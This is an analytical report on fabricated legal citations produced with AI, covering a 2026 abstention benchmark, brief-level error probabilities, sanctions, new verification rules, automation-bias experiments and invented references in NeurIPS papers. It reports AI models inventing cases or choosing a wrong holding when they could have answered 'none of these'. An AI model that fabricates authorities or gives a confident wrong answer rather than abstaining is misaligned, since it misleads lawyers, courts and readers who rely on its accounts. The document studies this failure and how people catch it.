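The figures aren't directly comparable with the 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools either, because those are shares of questions that got a hallucinated answer, and one answer can contain many citations.

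No one seems to have repeated the Princeton test on models released in 2026. In the closest experiment, from *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026), models read a passage from a court opinion and chose from a list what the cited case had decided. For 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, the correct answer was missing and the model should have chosen "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash wrongly chose a listed decision for 38% of those passages, GPT-6 Luna for 67% and Claude Haiku 5.5 for 81%. GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did so for 86%.

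These numbers are not rates of fabrication. The models chose from a short list of real holdings and could not search for the case, and all of them were cheap models running with little or no reasoning. The experiment shows that several models of 2026 still tend to give a wrong authority rather than none, and this tendency is behind many of the false citations in court. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a second model agreed cut its wrong citations from 18.4% of all passages to 9.4%. It also made more work for people, because the share of passages flagged for review even though the right answer was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

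### From one citation to a whole brief

A 1.23% error rate sounds safe, but a brief contains many citations. Suppose that each citation has the same chance p of being false, and that one error doesn't make another more likely. The chance that a brief with n citations contains at least one false one is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The brief in *Lacey* had 27 citations. If 1.23% of citations were fake, a brief of that length would have about a 28% chance of containing at least one fake. At 6.57%, the chance would be 84%. The appeals briefs that Liu and colleagues studied had an average of 87 citations. For a brief of that length, the chance would be about 66% at the lower rate and more than 99% at the higher one. A lawyer who files such drafts unchecked will be caught fairly soon, even with the best model in the test.

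The 84% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is probably wrong. A model is more likely to invent cases when few real ones exist on the point, so errors should cluster in some briefs. If every affected brief had nine bad citations out of 27, an overall rate of 6.57% would mean that only about 20% of briefs were affected. The 84% figure also assumes that ChatGPT supplied all 27 citations, but in most of the large-firm cases, people found many of the citations in the ordinary way.

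Clustering also affects how well a spot check works. Wilner found about nine problems among the 27 citations in *Lacey*. If someone had picked three citations at random and compared them fully with their sources, the chance of hitting at least one problem would have been

1 − (18/27 × 17/26 × 16/25) ≈ 72%

But only two of the nine problems were cases that did not exist. A checker who picked three citations at random and checked only whether each case existed would have had a 21% chance of finding one of those two. The table gives the chances for larger samples from a 27-citation brief.

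| Bad citations in the brief | Check 3 | Check 10 | Check 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 37% | 74% |
| 2 | 21% | 61% | 94% |
| 9 | 72% | 99% | 100% |

A small random check can expose a draft with many bad citations, but it is poor evidence that a draft has none. If two of a draft's 27 citations are bad, a checker would need to open 21 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. At five minutes each, skipping the other six saves half an hour, and a checker who finds a bad citation then has to look up the rest anyway.

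A lawyer can improve on a random sample by checking citations that were added late or come from obscure courts. The defence in the Victorian murder case instead checked only the initial citations.

### Whether sanctions have reduced the cases

Courts have cited the rising number of cases as a reason for heavier penalties. Judge Manasco did so in *Johnson v. Dunn*, and Liu and colleagues quote an Indiana federal court that concluded in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". The American Bar Association's July 2024 opinion does not seem to have stopped the rise either. US cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025.

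Far more lawyers were using AI by 2025, so the count could have risen even if sanctions reduced the error rate. If sanctions halved the chance that an AI-assisted filing contained a fake, but the number of such filings quadrupled, the count would still double. From 2024 to 2025 the count rose nearly fifteenfold. Assuming that courts were equally good at noticing errors in both years, AI use would have had to grow by more than that for the error rate to have fallen, which is a lot for one year. The pace in 2026 has been a little more than double that of 2025, and growth in AI use could more easily explain that increase.

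Courts have probably become better at noticing fabricated citations, since judges and opponents have learned to look for them. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains much of the increase, and asks why, if it does, nobody has found many older cases from 2023 and 2024. Vaquill AI's October 2026 count gives this objection some support, since it still has only 18 cases involving American lawyers from those two years. But Charlotin lists decisions in which a judge discussed the problem, so a fake case that nobody noticed in 2023 would not appear, and few people go back to check the briefs in a closed case.

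Cases appear to be declining in 2026. Robert gives Charlotin's figures as 462 cases in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The decline may partly reflect delays in adding cases to the list. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 of the 2,334 cases for earlier years. The list had only 690 entries in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin must have added about 250 of those earlier cases later, apart from a few that courts decided in the last two weeks of the year. If he finds the 2026 cases equally late, the recent figures will rise, and the drop from 462 to 376 could easily disappear. The fourth-quarter drop is harder to explain this way, because 117 cases in less than eight weeks is a pace of about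 200 a quarter.

People who represent themselves offer a rough comparison with lawyers. Courts can fine these litigants or dismiss their cases, but they have no licence to lose and few read bar opinions. If professional discipline were deterring lawyers, the lawyers' share of the cases should have fallen. In October 2025, Pfefferkorn found 114 cases by lawyers and 160 by people representing themselves, so lawyers accounted for 42%. A year later, their share was 40% in Vaquill AI's figures.

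The stable share of cases involving lawyers is weak evidence against a strong deterrent effect. The case for deterrence is slightly weaker still, because growth in lawsuits filed without lawyers should have lowered that share even without deterrence. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that one employment-law firm found a 49% rise in employment suits of this kind in a single year. But lawyers' use of AI may have grown even faster, in which case a stable share would be consistent with some deterrence.

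Punishment may deter the lawyers who receive it more than it deters others. Only five lawyers appeared more than once among Pfefferkorn's 114 cases, all of them from solo or small practices. One of them had four cases within 30 days, which left little time for a sanction to change that lawyer's behavior. Butler Snow and Gordon Rees both introduced stricter citation rules after their lawyers were caught. However, embarrassment alone might have prompted those changes, and two years is a short time to observe repeat offences.

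For everybody else, the threat of a penalty is modest. Vaquill AI found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 entries for American lawyers, with a median of $3,000, and a professional sanction in 116. More importantly, a penalty can't deter a lawyer who doesn't know he is taking a risk. Schwartz thought that ChatGPT was a search engine, and Cranford did not know that Reeves had used it. Heavier fines for using AI carelessly would not have deterred either of them, though a credible threat of punishment for signing papers without checking them might have deterred Cranford.

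### Rules that make the signer verify

The Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), issued on June 26, proposes that anyone who signs a filing represents that they have reviewed it and verified its accuracy, "including that the legal citations, quotations, and holdings are not fabricated". The rule would apply whether or not anyone had used AI.

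The Texas draft's wording is stricter than that of federal Rule 11. The draft keeps a reasonable-inquiry standard for whether a filing is groundless but does not apply it to the promise about citations. A signer who had only asked a trusted colleague would struggle to say truthfully that he had verified the citations himself. On this reading, a one-minute conversation with Ayala would not have protected Morgan. But like Rule 11, the draft requires only one signature, so a supervising partner could avoid the promise by not signing.

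According to the court's comment, the draft is not meant to govern disputes about how to interpret real authorities. That exception is sensible because lawyers honestly disagree about what cases mean. But it could also give some protection to a lawyer who cites a real case for a point the case doesn't support, which happened in about 42% of the matters on Charlotin's list.

The Supreme Court of Texas took comments on the rule until September 1, 2026 and expected it to take effect on October 1. In early September, the court's *Rules Advisories* listed only the preliminary approval, and in October *Commit or Abstain?* still described the rule as a proposal. No final order has been widely reported.

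California's proposal began with a request from the state's Supreme Court in August 2025. An early draft, quoted in LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026), would have required lawyers to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment" on the output of any technology they used for a client. Read literally, that included basic tools such as spellcheckers. After public comments, the drafting committee replaced this requirement with duties to exercise professional judgment about the use of technology and to verify authorities cited to clients and other parties.

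The part about courts did not change. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment to the rule on candour explaining that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist, are accurate, and are not fabricated, misstated or taken out of context. This covers misused real cases more clearly than the Texas draft does. Another comment would tell managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI. A second round of public comment closed on August 6, 2026, and California had not adopted the amendments as of October, according to *Commit or Abstain?*.

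Florida's new rule makes a lawyer's signature a representation that the lawyer has verified the legal authorities, as the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Ethics Watch* explains. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes the rule as requiring filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

Other courts have tied the duty to the use of AI. Connecticut's state judges require lawyers and people representing themselves to independently verify citations and evidence that generative AI produced, and threaten to end the cases of those who don't, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. In November 2026, Henderson reported in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had made human review mandatory for all filings that use AI. The Fifth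 Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a certification rule on AI but decided against it, according to Vaquill AI.

A duty that applies only when AI is used has the same weakness as Butler Snow's old policy, since it does not help a signer who does not know that a colleague used AI. The Texas and Florida rules avoid this problem by requiring the signer to verify every authority, wherever it came from.

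## Experiments and audits on how experts check

Rules like those in Texas and Florida make the signer responsible for verifying citations, but they can't ensure that the signer checks them well. The lawyers in the court cases mostly failed to check because they trusted an experienced colleague, thought someone else was checking, or had never had a problem before. Researchers have studied similar behaviour in hospitals, cockpits and law schools. Much of their work concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

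### Experienced radiologists and wrong suggestions

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

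A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. The table shows the results of each study by readers' level of experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Harmless scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
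|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both studies. The most experienced aneurysm readers were no more likely to see a problem when the AI falsely reported one, though each group gave only 30 such ratings, so this could be chance. In the mammography study, even the most experienced radiologists got more than half the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The drop from 82.3% accuracy with correct suggestions probably overstates the harm compared with having no AI, because those suggestions may have helped.

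These results apply only partly to cite-checking. A radiologist can compare the suggestion with the image on the screen, but a partner who reads a brief sees the citation without the opinion, so the partner's experience helps much less until someone opens the case.

### Physicians who read the AI's sources

The closest medical parallel to cite-checking is an experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). It gave 16 multiple-choice questions each to 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after residency. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own answer.

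Overall, CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing CORA's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support CORA's answer, they kept their own in only 8 of 23.

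The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which answers had convincing sources. The questions with misleading sources may have been harder, or physicians who were already unsure may have read the sources more generously. It was also reasonable to give the sources some weight. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a source supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when none did, with support judged by a majority of the physicians who rated the sources.

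This experiment is more relevant to misused real cases than to invented ones, because CORA's sources existed and the physicians could read them. The physicians worked as a careful cite-checker would, but many still dropped a correct answer because a source seemed to fit. Latham's reviewers may have made a similar mistake in *Concord* when they judged that the article supported Chen's margin of error.

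Other studies have found that wrong advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which incorrect AI recommendations made 223 healthcare professionals less accurate than they were without help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists. Biased output removed much of the benefit, and having the model reason further did not restore it.

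Medical specialists therefore seem to gain less from AI advice than beginners do, and to resist bad advice somewhat better. If lawyers are similar, seniority should give some protection when they work in their own field and can judge the content. Schwartz and Preston lacked this protection because both were working outside their field.

### Whether a second person helps

Several lawyers trusted a document because other people were also reviewing it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested a version of this idea in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) by comparing two-person crews with people working alone on tasks in which an automated aid sometimes failed. They counted omission errors, in which the aid gives no warning and the person misses the problem, and commission errors, in which the person follows a wrong instruction from the aid even though other information contradicts it.

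Crews made both errors as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

Robinson's mistake in *Meni-Siliga* was close to an omission error. She thought her software was checking the citations, so she was reassured when it flagged nothing. Cranford's case fits neither type of error well, because he did not know that a machine was involved and had seen nothing that contradicted the citations. If the training result holds for lawyers, a course on AI will help them question an answer that looks wrong, but will help less when nothing looks wrong, as was true of most of the fabricated citations in these cases.

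Unlike a crew, which works side by side, lawyers usually review a draft one after another. In principle, separate reviews can work much better. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, independently of each other, only 4% get past both. Breast screening sometimes uses this approach. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists did double readings, in which two people assess the same images, and then held discussions to reach a consensus.

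Legal reviewers rarely work independently. Lunsford read less closely because Reeves had already reviewed the document, and Vahedy thought someone had cite-checked the outline before he received it. Adding reviewers also helps little if each opens only a few cases. If three lawyers each open a random tenth of the citations in a brief, the chance that none of them opens a particular fake is 0.9³, or about 73%. If all three open the same tenth, such as the first few citations, the chance is 90%.

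Evidence from aviation gives only limited support to the idea that signing a document makes lawyers more careful because they will have to answer for it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of planes with computerised cockpits fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

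That second finding came from an after-the-fact analysis, and careful people may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Still, it fits the court cases. Morgan was formally accountable for the *Wadsworth* motions once his name was on them, but he considered them Ayala's job.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared but that they would have expected to see. Sworn accounts of a review may contain the same kind of mistake. Someone who normally opens every source might honestly remember opening one they skipped. Sawyer testified that he recalled reviewing a paper that did not exist, which may have been a lie or a false memory of this kind.

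### Warnings, rewards and deadlines

Many firms have responded to fabricated citations by warning their lawyers about AI. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes several experiments relevant to how well such warnings work.

In the most relevant experiment, researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then used it for both tasks. Those who had read the warning about sources were significantly more likely to check the summaries. The warning about mathematics had no significant effect, and some students said they already trusted AI to do maths. Some also said the time limit had made them check less.

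This is fairly encouraging for law firms, because a cite-check is much more like checking a source than solving an equation. But the students knew they were using ChatGPT, whereas Cranford did not know his draft contained AI output.

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School tried paying people for correct answers and telling them after each item whether they were right. Both measures reduced reliance on faulty AI but didn't eliminate it. Lawyers get much slower feedback. A fake citation may go unnoticed for weeks or forever, and the lawyer who filed it will take the lack of objections as a sign that the method works.

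Even direct and painful feedback sometimes fails to stop a lawyer from citing invented cases. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite any more of them. One justice noted that the lawyer then cited more "at the end of the very next sentence".

Another experiment put participants under more emotional pressure by asking them to classify images as civilians or enemy combatants and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each classification at random. Participants' first judgments were mostly accurate, but they changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed. They seemed to take the task seriously, so carelessness is not a good explanation. A lawyer who can't find a chatbot's citation on Westlaw has better evidence against the chatbot than these participants had against the robot, since they relied on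 a first impression of a blurry image.

### When errors are rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that people searching pictures for a target miss it more often when few of the pictures contain one. In later experiments, some of the misses were hasty answers that people corrected when they had the chance, but others remained.

Fabricated citations were extremely rare for most of a senior lawyer's career. Morgan Lewis found none among more than 2,400 citations in Butler Snow's Alabama filings. Errors are far more common in the experiments on automation bias. Twelve of the last 40 suggestions in the mammography study were wrong. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer, to study how such a high share affects radiologists. Participants in these studies had more reason to be suspicious than a partner reading a colleague's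 brief, so the studies may understate how easily a rare error gets through.

The rarity of fake citations should matter less once somebody runs a search. A tired radiologist can look straight at a tumour and miss it, but a Westlaw search won't find an invented case, however rare fakes are. However, a lawyer who has checked a thousand citations without finding a fake has little motivation to check the next one.

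### Law students with AI tools

Experiments on legal work have mostly measured speed and quality. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis was only slightly and inconsistently better.

A second trial, led by Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning, also counted hallucinations. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that 127 law students completed six assignments without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves real sources before it answers. Both tools improved the quality of four of the six assignments, but the evidence that they improved accuracy was mixed.

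| Condition | Hallucinations in the finished work |
|---|---|
| No AI | 4 |
| Vincent AI | 3 |
| o1-preview | 11 |

If the students divided the assignments evenly, each condition had about 254, so even with o1-preview there was only about one hallucination in every 23 assignments. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, the company that makes Vincent AI, emphasised that the tool hallucinated less than humans, but the difference was one hallucination. Even the gap between 4 and 11 could be chance, since a split at least that uneven would happen about 12% of the time if the two conditions had the same true rate.

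The totals cover hallucinations in general, not just invented cases, and include only the errors that remained when the students handed in their work. A study of checking would need to count both the errors the model made and the ones the students caught. o1-preview may have invented 12 things, of which the students caught one, or 100, of which they caught 89.

In April 2026, Schwarcz and three colleagues published another trial with about 100 upper-level law students. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise a legal rule from five supplied sources. Everyone then wrote a memo applying the rule to a client's problem without AI, and had 20 minutes to revise it with Gemini.

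The students who had used AI at the start did better even on the part done without it. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that the revision often improved weaker memos but made some of the stronger ones worse. Good students accepted changes that damaged their work, even though they had just spent hours on the problem.

The result is relevant to lawyers who use AI to polish a finished document, like the Buchalter associate who used it for "wordsmithing". A short deadline probably made the problem worse. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are very short of time or mentally exhausted.

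The students worked from supplied sources, so this trial could not test whether they would notice an invented case. No published experiment appears to have tested that with practising lawyers. Liu and colleagues planted errors but tested only AI systems on them.

Other evidence on lawyers' habits is also thin. Garner, who writes about language for the ABA Journal, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check their citations. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had come across fabricated citations reported verifying more often. The students may have overstated how often they verify, since they know which answer is expected. The paper recommends studying practising advocates and judges next to find out whether experience reduces automation bias.

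A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give lawyers of different seniority the same 27-citation brief with two invented cases in it, along with Westlaw access and a realistic deadline. They could tell some lawyers that a trusted partner had added the citations, others that a colleague had already checked them, and others that AI had helped. Recording which cases each lawyer opened would show whether those who missed the invented cases hadn't checked them or had checked without noticing the problem, a distinction court records often don't make clear.

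### Invented references at a leading AI conference

Scientific peer review is a larger natural test of how experts check citations. Several experts in the field review each paper, and they can look up any reference in a search engine. Some of the best evidence comes from NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious AI research conferences.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false references, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. According to its report, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, software flagged every reference it could not match online, and a person then examined each one. The company counted references that had invented authors or titles or that blended several real papers into one. It excluded spelling mistakes, dead links and other errors that a human might plausibly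 make.

Shmatko and colleagues published a list of 100 confirmed cases and said they had found hundreds. (They give the number of papers on the list as 51 in one place and 53 in another.) One paper accounts for 13 of the 100. Many of the references look convincing, but some do not:

- one names its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith"
- another was written by "Firstname Lastname and Others"
- a third credits "Author Song and AnotherAuthor Zhang"

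A reader who knows nothing about machine learning could find these citations suspicious. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper, and the organisers had told reviewers that year to flag hallucinations.

The NeurIPS board replied that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, their content was not necessarily invalid. For example, it said, an author might have given a language model a partial description of a real source and asked for a formatted reference. Goldman (2026) prints the full statement in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*.

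Real citations do sometimes turn into false ones, as *Concord* showed. One research team told GPTZero that its NeurIPS paper was meant to cite a real article called "Mine your own view", but the reference had turned into an invented one beginning with "Mineclip". The board's explanation doesn't account for how the errors passed review, because a reader who looked up the reference would have failed to find it, whatever the author had intended.

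Reviewers may never have seen some of the false references, because GPTZero scanned the final papers and authors revise their papers after acceptance. Lawyers face the same problem when a partner adds a case after the cite-check. Late changes can't explain every miss, though, since GPTZero had also found 50 hallucinated references in papers still under review for another conference, ICLR, where three to five reviewers had missed each one.

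GPTZero profits from alarm about false references, and ICLR has since hired it to check submissions. But independent researchers have found the same problem. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. For *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem built a tool that searches several databases and then the web.

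| Audit | Papers | What it counted | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | At least one reference on the list of 100 | About 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight conferences, 2025 | At least one reference with an untraceable or wrong title | 1.61% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | At least two references that are probably hallucinated | About 5% |

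The first figure is a minimum, because the list contains only some of the references that GPTZero found. Xu and colleagues compared only titles, so they would miss a real title with invented authors. But their count also includes ordinary human mistakes, and the rate already averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024. Russinovich and colleagues also counted references with substantially wrong author lists, and found probable hallucinations even in award-winning papers.

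Automated counts can also be too high. Of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged, people confirmed only 739 as invalid. In a separate audit, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), software failed to verify 939 of 5,514 references. Garbled text extraction apparently caused nearly four-fifths of those failures, and only about 5% of the unverified references had no close match to a real source. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, found 30 hallucinated references, but most of the suspicious references it examined were ordinary errors.

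Xu and colleagues also surveyed researchers about how they check references. Only 30 answered as reviewers, so the percentages for that group are rough. About 77% of the reviewers did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one in a submission. Yet 41% of the researchers who used AI said they often or very often saw it invent references.

When asked who was mainly responsible for accurate references, 91.5% of all respondents named the authors and 3.2% named the reviewers. Lunsford's group at Butler Snow had a similar understanding that whoever adds an authority has verified it. Under such a rule, three more expert readers add almost no protection against invented references, because none of them thinks that looking for fakes is part of the job.

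The reviewers' neglect makes some sense because a check would rarely find anything. At the 2025 rate of 1.61%, someone who reviews five papers a year would encounter an invalid reference about once in 12 years, and might have to look up 30 to 50 references in each paper to find it. A lawyer who signs a brief has a much stronger duty to check and usually far more at stake, so the same reasoning is a poor excuse in court.

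### The difference between judging and looking up

Most of this research may not apply to fabricated citations. The radiologists and physicians had to make difficult judgments, and the people in Wolfe's experiments had to find something in a picture, whereas a lawyer can check whether *Booth v. Allstate* exists by typing the name into Westlaw. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* similarly distinguishes errors that a database lookup can expose from those that can be detected only with access to the opinion.

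The research partly supports this objection. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. On that basis, lawyers should do better with invented cases than radiologists do with ambiguous images, because a lawyer can check whether a case exists in about a minute.

Automation bias can help explain why a lawyer doesn't spend that minute checking, but it is a weak excuse, because the duty to check exists precisely for citations that look fine. It also isn't the right explanation for several of the court cases, in which people trusted another person. Morgan and Goody never saw the *Wadsworth* motions, and Cranford, Keech and Vahedy did not know that a machine had written anything. The NeurIPS audit is a better comparison for them than the medical experiments, since the NeurIPS reviewers could also have looked up the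 references and generally left that to the authors.

Looking up references is also becoming cheap. Russinovich and colleagues report that one large scan cost about $0.04 per paper. At that rate, checking all the papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost a little over $200. People still have to examine what the software flags, which can be slow. Sixteen people took about a month to go through Xu and colleagues' 2,530 flagged references. But a single brief produces only a handful of flags, and a law firm with Westlaw can resolve most of them quickly.

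The objection is weaker once the lawyer has opened the opinion. Deciding whether a real case supports a sentence takes judgment, much as it did when CORA's users assessed its sources, and the lawyer has usually read the brief's description of the case first. That description may be a parenthetical that AI wrote to fit the argument. Lawyers might be harder to mislead if they read the opinion before the sentence that cites it, but nobody seems to have tested this.
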